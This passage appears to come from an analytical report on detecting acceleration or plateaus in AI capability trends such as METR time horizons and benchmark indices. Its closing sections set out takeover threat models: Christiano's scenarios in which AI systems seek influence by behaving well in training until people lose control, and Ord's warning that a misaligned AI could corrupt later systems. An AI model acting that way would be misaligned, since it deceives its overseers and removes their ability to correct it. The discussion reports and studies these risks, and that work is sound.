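If the doubling time halved over the three years, the analyst would therefore report no significant acceleration about half the time.

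Adding models improves the test only slowly. With 30 models instead of 15, the smallest acceleration that the test detects 80% of the time is a fall in doubling time from 5.5 months to 2.7. With 15 models, either halving the scatter or spreading the models over six years reduces this to a fall from 4.8 months to 2.9. With only a year and a half of data, the doubling time would have to fall from ten years to 1.8 months.

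The formula is approximate. If the first and last models fall exactly at the ends of the period, and the analyst has to estimate the scatter from the same 15 models, 80% power requires a *c* of about 0.52.

### Real scatter and shared errors

A scatter of half a doubling is realistic for METR's older measurements but low for its newest. In METR's note on the limitations of time horizons, Kwa writes that the error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. A factor of two is one doubling, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so measurement error alone produces a scatter of about half a doubling. METR's long trend implies a similar scatter of 0.4 to 0.6 doublings, based on an R² of 0.96 to 0.98 over about ten doublings.

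On the original tasks, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. METR (2026) reduced this ratio to 2.3 by adding long tasks, but that still corresponds to a standard error of about 0.6 doublings. Cotra's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.9 doublings.

Some of this error does not affect a test for acceleration, because an error shared by all the models does not change the trend's curvature. Kwa notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate error bars suggest.

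Errors that only neighbouring models share are more damaging, because a run of lucky scores at the end of the series looks like acceleration. Suppose the correlation between successive models' errors is 0.5 and halves with each further step. The standard error of *c* in the example then rises by about a third, to 0.26, and the doubling time must fall from 10.3 months to 2.2 for the test to have 80% power. An analyst who ignored the correlation would also wrongly find a bend in steady growth about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

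Kwa reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's concern that errors in the estimated lengths of METR's long tasks could distort the measured acceleration in 2025. If such an error made the time horizons of the five newest models in the example 50% too long, the fitted *c* would be too high by 0.13, or two thirds of a standard error. Testing more models on the same tasks would not remove this bias.

### Stating a bound

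Suppose the fitted *c* is 0.10, about half a standard error from zero, so the analyst reports that the acceleration is "not significant". The 95% interval, from −0.28 to 0.48, is more informative. At the low end, the doubling time lengthened from 2.9 months to 4.8, and at the high end it shortened from 6.3 months to 2.5. Two years after the last model, the low end implies a time horizon about a ninth as long as a straight line predicts, and the high end implies one about 45 times as long.

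Some forecasts depend heavily on this curvature. Kwa gives the example of the AI Futures Project's timelines model, in which one parameter sets how super-exponentially time horizons grow. Changing that parameter can move the date of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050, and he says there is little data on its value.

Showing that any acceleration is small requires an equivalence test. The analyst chooses the smallest value of *c* that would matter, assumes the true value is at least that large, and looks for evidence against that assumption. Growth counts as "equivalent to steady" if the whole 90% interval for *c* lies inside the stated bounds.

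If the bounds are 0.22 either side of zero, the upper bound corresponds to a doubling time that falls from 4.5 months to 3.0. The 90% interval in the example extends 0.32 either side of the estimate, so even a fitted *c* of exactly zero would fail. With the same scatter and three-year span, an analyst would need about 97 models for an 80% chance of passing when growth really is steady, or about 70 to exclude only acceleration.

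The bound must depend on what the forecast is for. An undetected *c* of 0.22 makes a straight-line forecast too low by a factor of about 1.6 six months after the data end, and almost six after two years. A government planning for the end of the decade could not ignore a *c* of this size, though a company planning its next release could. Results such as Epoch AI's flat WeirdML trend would be easier to use if they included an interval and a bound chosen this way.

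### How soon a sudden speed-up would show

An abrupt change is easier to detect than a gradual one. In the example, the test detects a doubling time that falls gradually from 5.4 months to 2.7 in about half of cases. If the doubling time instead stays at 5.4 months for a year and a half and then suddenly drops to 2.7, an analyst who knows the date of the change and fits two connected lines would detect it in 96% of cases.

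*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used artificial data to study how quickly an acceleration would become detectable. In its main example, about 600 models are released between 2020 and 2030, each with scores on roughly a quarter of 30 benchmarks. Their abilities rise steadily until the start of 2027 and twice as fast after that. The detection method estimates the abilities from the scores, fits a line with one change of slope to the leading models, and reports an acceleration if the slope rises by more than a set factor.

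With moderate noise, the method detected a doubled pace within two to three months when all models sped up. The delay depended mostly on noise, and the size of the speed-up made little difference. When the noise rose from half the baseline level to four times that level, detection took about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

This speed came with many false alarms. In artificial data with no acceleration, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% of the time in some settings. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace has just doubled, a positive result would raise that estimate only to about 40%, even if the method never missed a real doubling. The paper recommends using the method, together with other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for further study.

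Detection would also take much longer with METR's data. The simulation has 60 models a year, and the paper's example noise level equals about a quarter of a doubling in the time horizon. With five models a year and a scatter of half a doubling, an overnight drop in the doubling time from 7 months to 3.5 would take about nine months to detect with 80% probability, even if the analyst knew the old trend and the date of the change exactly.

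On real scores, the method found that the slope rose in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 ability units a year. The ratio, 1.95, was just short of the paper's threshold of 2, so the change did not count as a detection. Reporting only whether the ratio passed the threshold would have turned a near-doubling of the pace into a null result. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7.

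### The case for a plateau

A short series can hide a slowdown as easily as an acceleration. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data, with its steepest point in June 2025, was one of their two arguments that progress may level off. For the other, they divided capability into two technologies:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

In this formula, *h* is the time horizon and *d* is the model's release date. The function b(d) is the quality of the base model, and r(d) is the quality of its reasoning, set to zero for models without reasoning. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ (gamma) set how much each part contributes. In the paper's preferred version, *b* and *r* are both S-curves. On this account, base models improved rapidly while developers scaled up data and model size, then began to level off as scaling became too expensive. Reasoning arrived in late 2024 and kept the total rising.

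In the fitted model, the base curve is steepest on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. The second date is more than six months after the release of the last model in the data, so it is an extrapolation.

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about how several S-curves can together resemble an exponential. It multiplies *k* S-curves of the same shape whose steepest points are evenly spaced, a distance α (alpha) apart. Long before the first of these points, every curve is growing exponentially, so the product grows as e^(kx), where *x* is time. Each curve that levels off takes one unit away from the growth rate. With three technologies, the rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 and then towards zero. Between the first and last steepest points, the product is roughly

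exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

After the last one, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

The growth rate in the theorem can only fall, because the logarithm of an S-curve always bends downward, and so does the logarithm of a product of S-curves. METR's series, however, bends upward around 2024. The fitted model can reproduce an upward bend because the factor 1 + γ₂ × r(d) starts at 1 instead of near zero, so reasoning has little effect at first and then a growing one. The theorem leaves out that feature and also fixes the number of technologies in advance. If researchers keep adding new ones at regular intervals, growth need not slow. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model builds in a plateau if there are no further breakthroughs, and they leave it to experts to judge how likely breakthroughs are.

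The fit gives little reason to prefer S-curves to exponentials. The mean squared error was 204 squared minutes when both parts were S-curves and 2,875 when both were exponentials. But the version with two exponentials includes METR's single exponential as a limiting case, with γ₂ close to zero, and METR's curve had an error of only 340. A general formula cannot fit worse than one of its special cases if both are fitted to minimize the same error. Ge and colleagues fitted their two-part model to successes and failures on individual tasks and then scored it in minutes, so the large error comes mainly from that mismatch.

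The original paper presents itself as "a competing hypothesis" and has a question in its title. The later conference version, *Position*, instead states in its title that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. Its abstract still describes the goal as showing that exponential forecasts are fragile, and the analysis supports that claim much better than it supports the new title.

### How the plateau forecast has fared

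*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's estimates as 92 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July. The single S-curve is steepest in June, between the two. A curve passing between these estimates would level off at twice its June height, or three to four hours.

| METR's estimate published | Model | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
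| Early March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| 8 May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| 20 November 2026 | Best public model, on new tasks | up to 27 hours | not given here |

METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, according to the update log on METR's page, but the preprint's data stop at the previous record-holder. The Opus 4.5 estimate was already above the likely ceiling, though its interval was wide enough to include that ceiling, whereas the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 excluded it.

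The two-part model should be judged separately, because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattened only after that. Results from spring 2026 should therefore have agreed with both curves, but growth was faster than either predicted. If METR's exponential passes through GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025 and doubles every seven months, it reaches about 5.6 hours in early May 2026, while the interval for Claude Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours.

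The November figures show no plateau, although reasoning should have passed its steepest point in June. However, METR had changed its tasks again, which weakens this evidence. A false plateau is also possible, because a test can run out of hard tasks while AI systems keep improving.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the single S-curve first in a list of plateaus that forecasters predicted too early. The list also includes repeated official forecasts that solar installations would level off, and United Nations projections of falling birth rates. Another of the essay's examples is more favorable to Ge and colleagues. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each with its own limit, and stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

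The essay recommends that people who do not know what drives a trend use Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, AI progress would have an even chance of continuing for another seven years and a 22% chance of stopping within two. But the result depends on the starting point, and the essay's own version counts from the last change in the trend. If that was the speed-up of April 2024, there is an even chance of another change in less than three years, which could be either a speed-up or a slowdown.

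*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a blog post about four benchmarks with percentage scores, defends S-curves. An exponential fitted to one of the benchmarks, GDPval, which compares AI systems' work with that of human experts, would have passed 100% around 21 April 2026. This is a good reason not to fit exponentials to percentages, but it is poor evidence of a plateau in ability, because a score capped at 100% flattens near the top even if ability rises steadily. The post also suggests that METR's trend may only mean that people run AI systems for longer. But time horizons measure how long tasks take people, and Kwa points out that AI systems are usually much faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

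### Turning points in epidemics

An S-curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential before its steepest point. If *E* is the level that the early exponential would have reached and *L* is the ceiling, the S-curve is log₂(1 + E/L) doublings below the exponential. At the steepest point, *E* equals *L* and the gap is one doubling. Two doubling times earlier, the gap is only about a third of a doubling. If the scatter has a standard deviation of half a doubling, a single model released at the steepest point would be only two standard deviations below the old trend, and earlier models would be hard to distinguish from the scatter.

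Epidemiologists face this problem with daily case counts. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) models the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain, with healthy people moving in and out of confinement. In the model, infections grow exponentially at first. After a lockdown the curve bends and settles into a second exponential, which declines if confinement is strict enough and keeps rising if it is not. Because the curve bends in both cases, the bend alone doesn't show whether infections will decline.

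The model, fitted to data up to 29 March 2020, by which time the curve was clearly bending, gave only a 26% chance that Spain's lockdown would bring infections to a peak, which they reached around 18 April. Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the forecast may have been reasonable for the rules in force when it was made. A slower stretch in METR's chart could be read in the same two ways, as the approach to a ceiling or as a change to a slower exponential.

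Cleaner data would not have removed the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues generated a complete, noiseless series from their model, using parameter values for which the lockdown fails to stop the epidemic. A fit to the growing phase still produced a wide range of possible outcomes, including a 3% chance that the lockdown would succeed. More days of data did not always narrow the range.

During the 2003 outbreak of SARS in Toronto, infections levelled off in March and then rose again in a second wave. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted S-curves to successively longer parts of the record and could identify the three turning points only five to ten days after they happened. The second wave's turning point was 24 May. With data up to 25 May, the estimated maximum number of cases was 223, with an interval of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271, and by 6 June it had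 settled at about 249, just outside the first interval. AI may have had a similar false plateau, since Ge and colleagues recall that many researchers thought capabilities were levelling off shortly before reasoning models arrived.

Knowing the mechanism behind a curve can help when the curve alone is not enough. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Brazil's 2015 and 2016 Zika outbreaks, found that estimates of an outbreak's final size converged only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. But the mosquitoes that spread Zika become scarce from May each year, so the turning point would probably come before then. When the researchers fixed it at an assumed date before May, the estimates converged as they added data.

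According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, AI forecasters understand how data centres work and what they cost to build, but they do not know how long researchers will keep finding ways round shortages of training data, or why scaling laws hold.

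## How the choice of measure limits forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Someone with an excellent record of forecasting benchmark scores may have no record of forecasting AI's effects on research or employment.

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance that some AI will have a 100-hour time horizon by the end of next year, and a government wants to know whether AI will by then be able to do most AI research unaided. The government also needs to know how likely that ability is with and without such a horizon. If the chance is 90% with a 100-hour horizon and 5% without one, the overall probability is about 65%. If the chance with the horizon is only 20%, the overall probability is about 16%. The government can't tell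 from the forecaster's record on time horizons whether 90% or 20% is right.

### Loss against benchmark indices

Different measures already give different results for the recent past. According to METR's analysis, as Techkoll reports it, the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as before, depending on how one fits the trend. Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) shows a break over the same months. An analyst would therefore report an acceleration after testing the loss, but a null result after testing either index.

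On 5 December, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a reason. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens, but loss measures only the first. A model that uses a long answer well can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model has hardly changed. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect both kinds of progress, and the balance between the two has shifted over time at OpenAI.

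Invented numbers show how this could hide a break. The gains are in index points a year.

| Period | Gain from better pretraining | Gain from better use of output tokens | Rise in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| 2026 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The index rises in a straight line although both of its sources change pace. A forecaster who extends that line assumes that one source will always speed up just as the other slows down. The index would rise by 22 points in 2027 if both sources ran at their faster pace, and by 6 points if both ran at their slower pace.

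METR published the idea as a research note, which gets less review than its reports and does not necessarily represent the organisation's view. One way to check the idea would be to test every model with the same small allowance of output tokens, since scores should then depart from their trend when the loss does. METR also sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat.

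Individual models show the same disagreement. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the losses of four OpenAI models beside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Lorica attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Three Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss is still good for forecasting some things, and Kaplan recommends it for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, a narrower question than how capable the finished model will be.

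Using a measure as a limit can also make it less useful for forecasting. According to the Chinese 凤凰网 news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan warned that a developer could meet a limit on loss at almost no cost by changing its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. He also expects such a limit to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Either response would break the past relation between loss and capability, so forecasts based on that relation would be wrong just when regulators came to rely on it.

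Agreement between measures is weaker evidence of a general speed-up than it appears. Epoch AI finds that progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 and progress on METR's time horizon by 40% in October 2024. Both measures emphasize programming and mathematics, so the two results may reflect the same change in what companies trained for, rather than being independent evidence about capability in general.

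### Benchmarks against work inside the companies

Naam makes the most direct attempt so far to compare benchmark forecasts with real work. He converts ECI scores into time horizons at 80% success and compares them with horizons for research work inside OpenAI and Google. The converted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Using the trajectory from the original *AI 2027* scenario instead gives ratios of 111 and 114.

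These ratios pair each company's internal figure with the ECI score of the same model. His much larger ratios for 1 September, 133 and 177, use the best model from any company, so about three quarters of their size comes from comparing one company's work with another company's model.

The 26.7 hours behind those larger ratios is also an extrapolation. METR's highest measured figure in November, 27 hours, was at 50% success. The 50% figure is usually four to six times the 80% figure, which would put the 80% figure between about 4.5 and 7 hours. That is still more than 20 times the roughly 12 minutes that Naam gives for OpenAI's internal work. His larger ratios therefore include both a large gap between benchmarks and work and a further gap between an extrapolated benchmark figure and a measured one.

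OpenAI's own accounts are harder to reduce to one number. In September, the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Twelve minutes and a few days can both describe the same system, because the longer figure applies to well-defined tasks and has no 80% requirement.

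OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), supplied the data for Naam's comparison. It tracks how much researchers use agents, how they spend their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research jobs without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running finished models). A single internal horizon averages results across these different kinds of work.

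The 46% figure also shows that the size of the gap depends heavily on the success rate used. If one logistic curve passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours, OpenAI's internal horizon at 50% success is a little over two hours. Naam's matched benchmark horizon is about 6.6 hours at 80%, which the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons would convert to 26 to 40 hours at 50%. The benchmark horizon is then 12 to 18 times the internal one, compared with 33 times at 80%. This calculation is rough, since the two internal figures may cover different jobs and months, but it suggests that the gap looks about twice as large at 80% as at 50%.

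In his addendum, Naam considers three objections: that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. He cannot settle the second because Anthropic has not released comparable data, and he criticises the company for that.

Impossible tasks could account for much of the difference between horizons on METR's tasks and on researchers' own jobs. METR mostly uses tasks that someone has completed, whereas a researcher may give an agent a job that nobody could do as described. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 400 minutes and an 80% horizon of 80 minutes on feasible jobs. If 15% of jobs at every length are impossible, the model has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Its measured 80% horizon then falls fivefold, to 16 minutes, with no change in the model. But real research includes impossible and badly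 described jobs, so a forecast of how much research AI will do should not simply leave them out.

### Ceilings

A set of tasks cannot measure ability much beyond its longest tasks. In March 2026, METR's set had no task longer than 30 hours. Suppose a model succeeds at 70% of 30-hour tasks. Its estimated 50% horizon is 80 hours if the logistic curve has a slope of 0.86 and 123 hours if the slope is 0.6, and the set has no tasks long enough to test which estimate is right.

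Close to the ceiling, better results on easy tasks can also lower a model's estimated 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The fitted curve was steeper without those failures. METR found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve could lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

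One of those variants, which gave every model the same slope, predicted results on held-out task families better than METR's standard method. With a common slope, the 50% and 80% horizons always grow at the same rate. Part of the apparent difference between the two trends may therefore be noise in the slopes, and both trends may give the same information to a forecaster who is picking the one that looks more convincing.

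A few tasks can determine a model's measured time horizon. When METR left out its public tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the change came from five machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR attributed the drop to the large influence that a few tasks can have.

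METR's length estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, because the largest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates. METR estimates that 80% of its guesses at a task's length are within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for this bias might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a forecast that starts from 8 hours instead of 12 reaches every later milestone about two months later.

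### Selection

Developers train models on tasks that are easy to score, and benchmark designers choose such tasks too. Naam points out that automatic grading favours well-defined tasks over messy ones. Benchmarks are therefore most likely to include the tasks on which models are improving fastest.

*How to game the METR plot* shows that a model's measured horizon can depend heavily on a few tasks. In METR's older set, only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon noticeably. Those tasks covered subjects such as machine-learning training and cybersecurity, on which companies were already working. The post argues that a rival could overtake the leaders on this measure by collecting many training examples in those two subjects. This argument is not evidence that anyone has done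 so.

The choice of benchmark tasks can make a forecast wrong even if nobody cheats. In a hypothetical case, 90% of a benchmark's tasks have checkable answers, compared with 40% of a job's tasks. At first, success on both kinds of task rises by 8 percentage points a year, so gains on the benchmark match gains on the job. Then developers train for checkable answers, and success on those tasks rises by 20 points a year while success on the rest rises by 5. Overall success now rises by 18.5 points a year on the benchmark and 11 on the job. Someone who forecasts the benchmark correctly but still assumes equal gains on the job will overstate progress on the job by about two thirds. Progress on the job did accelerate, though, so it would also be wrong to dismiss the benchmark's acceleration as an illusion.

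### The curve in *AI 2027*

Forecasters often predict an intermediate measure and convert it into what they want to know. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used past data to test six methods of predicting benchmark scores. Some methods predicted the scores directly from release date or computing power, while others first predicted a general measure of ability. The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 had a more ambitious target. It used METR's time horizon to predict when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply.

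One version of that model extrapolated the time horizon until it was long enough for such a coder. It included ordinary exponential growth but also gave considerable weight to a super-exponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Its authors noted that horizons had recently grown faster than over the whole period since 2019. They also argued that long tasks have much in common, so going from one-year to two-year tasks should require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

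The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting length, so the curve is strangely insensitive to what AI can do today. The next table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours).

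| Horizon at the start | Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 seconds | 69 months | 36 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 114 months | 42 months |

Starting from a horizon 60,000 times shorter delays the result by six years on the exponential curve but by only 14 months on the super-exponential one. titotal also objected that the super-exponential curve fit METR's earlier data poorly, and that general reasons to expect acceleration do not favor a formula with a built-in singularity over other formulas that accelerate.

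Eli Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both worked on the forecast. He accepted that titotal had found some mistakes and unclear passages, and offered a $500 bounty in thanks. He maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility and challenged critics to produce a better model. At first he did not expect the criticism to change the group's median date much, but he later added that it might.

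The reply's main point holds, because an early date is possible even if the curve is faulty. But titotal was right about how much the curve contributed. A reader might think the forecast extends METR's measurements, when the date on the super-exponential branch depends largely on an assumed 10%.

Later results offer a weak test of the two curves. Starting from 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025, the super-exponential curve gives 12 hours for November 2026 and the exponential gives 5.4 hours. METR's best public result implies 4.5 to 7 hours, which is closer to the exponential. But the curves are only a little over one doubling apart, and METR has changed its tasks since March 2025. Neither curve was meant to predict the 12 minutes that Naam reports for work inside OpenAI.

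### How forecasts have scored

In the broadest recent check on forecasters, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on general forecasting questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

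Todd's own forecast was also too low, though he was more bullish than most. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July.

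This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress on benchmarks, but a weaker reason to shift every forecast about AI by the same amount. Selection helps most on tasks with checkable answers, such as FrontierMath. Revenue is closer to an outcome, since customers pay for work they find useful, but it also depends on prices and on how fast companies adopt new tools.

The misses were also correlated. Suppose that 40 questions all depend on whether one training method keeps working, and that a forecaster gives each a 70% chance of the slower answer. If the method keeps working, all 40 forecasts miss together, and a calibrated forecaster should see this happen 30% of the time. A single 18-month run cannot distinguish bad calibration from one large surprise that everyone shared. It is more informative that superforecasters did worse than AI experts, because both groups faced the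 same surprise.

### Linking a measure to outcomes

A time horizon is a poor guide to how much work people can delegate to an AI unless we also know how long supervision takes. Suppose an AI succeeds half the time at a task that takes a person eight hours, and the person does the task by hand after each failure. If writing the instructions takes half an hour and checking the result takes an hour, the person spends 5.5 hours per task on average. If checking takes four hours, the average rises to 8.5 hours, which is slower than working without the AI. Some work also needs far more than 50% reliability. A model with a ten-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86 reaches 98% only on tasks of up to six or seven minutes.

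Activity inside a company is one step closer to the outcome, but OpenAI warned in September that the overall pace of research would probably not rise as fast as its counts of code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked for signs of acceleration outside the benchmarks. Revenue seemed to be accelerating, but mainly because of Anthropic, whose growth could slow once it caught up with OpenAI. Prices for computing power might have been rising, as one would expect if better algorithms made each chip more valuable. Researchers had become noticeably more productive, though he doubted this was enough to speed up progress much.

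The few attempts to connect the ECI with real research suggest correcting it in different directions. Naam finds that horizons extrapolated from the index greatly overstate what AI can do inside OpenAI and Google. Davidson concludes nearly the opposite from METR's assessment of Anthropic, where about two years' worth of ordinary progress on the index came with much more extra research labour than he had expected. The two claims are compatible because Naam mostly considers how long a task AI can finish alone, while Davidson mostly considers how much AI adds to the work of the people supervising it. But a forecaster who has only the index cannot tell which correction to apply.

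Better evidence would come from testing the same models on both benchmarks and real research jobs. Every few months, a company could draw a random sample of these jobs, have reviewers grade the results without knowing whether a person or an AI produced them, and publish success rates by job length and type alongside each model's benchmark scores. Forecasters could use the benchmark scores to predict the success rates before seeing them, building a record of how well benchmarks predict performance on real work.

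Such a record would show how much a more accurate benchmark forecast would improve a forecast of internal horizons. If benchmark horizons predicted internal horizons only to within a factor of 4, and a forecaster could predict benchmark horizons to within a factor of 1.5, the forecast of internal horizons would be accurate to within a factor of about 4.2, assuming independent errors. A perfect benchmark forecast would reduce that factor only to 4.

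## What rejecting a growth law says about catastrophic takeoff

A null result on AI progress can look reassuring, because steady growth seems to mean that no runaway rise in capability is under way. Written out in full, the argument from a null result to safety has five premises:

1. A catastrophic takeoff requires super-exponential growth in AI capability.
2. If a catastrophic takeoff is coming, that growth has already begun.
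3. The capability measure records the growth.
4. The test can detect the growth in the data available.
5. The test found no super-exponential growth.

If all five are true, no catastrophic takeoff is coming. The fifth is a test result, but the other four are assumptions, and the conclusion no longer follows if any of them is false. If each assumption has a 90% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is only about 66%.

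### Catastrophe at a steady pace

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad points out that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold if it grew 2% a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. But the speed depends entirely on the doubling time. METR's time horizons have recently doubled every 3.6 months, and at that rate a quantity rises a thousandfold in three years. A time horizon is not intelligence, but its growth shows that exponential growth can be very fast.

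Ord describes three dangers that do not require the doubling time to keep shrinking. In Ord's example, AI makes research ten times faster. A company three months behind the leader would then be behind by two and a half years of progress at the old pace, so one company would be more likely to win outright. If new models still came out every four months, each would bring more than three years of progress at the old pace, and society would have little chance to learn from the harm done by moderately capable models. Ord also warns that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every system built after it.

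Falling costs could be disruptive even if the best AI stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. One of their examples of work that could become cheap is a search that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Every attacker could then afford such searches, as could defenders.

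*Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerous to ski down. In the forecast it discusses, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Linear growth of about 27 percentage points a year would produce the same increase in that time.

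### Losing control without an explosion

People could also lose control while AI improves at a pace they can follow. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, describes two ways this might happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. An AI system can learn by trial and error to reduce reported crime, for example, but that number also falls if the police suppress complaints and hide their failures. In the first of Christiano's scenarios, people correct such problems for a while, until the system becomes too complex for them to understand. They may get richer throughout, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

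In Christiano's other story, AI systems that seek influence have a reason to do well in training and behave well afterwards, because that is how they gain it. Companies, police forces and armies come to depend on AI so heavily that society could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster could then set off a cascade of failures. The collapse would be sudden even without a jump in capability, because people would depend on systems that no longer had a reason to cooperate.

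Many writers on AI risk call the slow version of this outcome gradual disempowerment. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that the most likely dangerous scenarios involve a world in which very few people understand the most important domains. AI capability could keep growing exponentially at a steady rate throughout such a scenario. More useful warning signs would be how often people overrule AI systems and whether people could still run essential services without AI.

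These stories are speculative, and Christiano concedes that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true. Slower progress would also give people more time to respond. Christiano calls fast takeoff a key risk factor but is scared even if the world has several years to respond. The premise that catastrophe *requires* super-exponential growth is therefore too strong, but it is much easier to defend the claim that such growth makes catastrophe more likely.

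### Feedback that has not started

Super-exponential growth may begin only after AI has taken over most of the work of AI research. Thorstad explains why with an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If nine tenths of a process can speed up and the remaining tenth can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

| Share of research time that AI reduces to almost nothing | Greatest possible speed-up |
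|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Thorstad presents such bottlenecks as a reason to doubt an explosion. But the same arithmetic means that growth could show little acceleration before an explosion. Suppose AI takes over another tenth of the work each year. After five years the pace of progress has at most doubled, and four years later it could be ten times the original. An analyst with noisy data from the first two or three years might well find no acceleration.

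The dispute is over whether AI can take over the last tenth, and data from partly automated research can't settle it. Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research has only just begun, and that nobody knows when frictions will start to slow it. To judge whether feedback is about to strengthen, an analyst should therefore look at which research tasks still need people and how quickly their number is falling.

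### Growth that the measure misses

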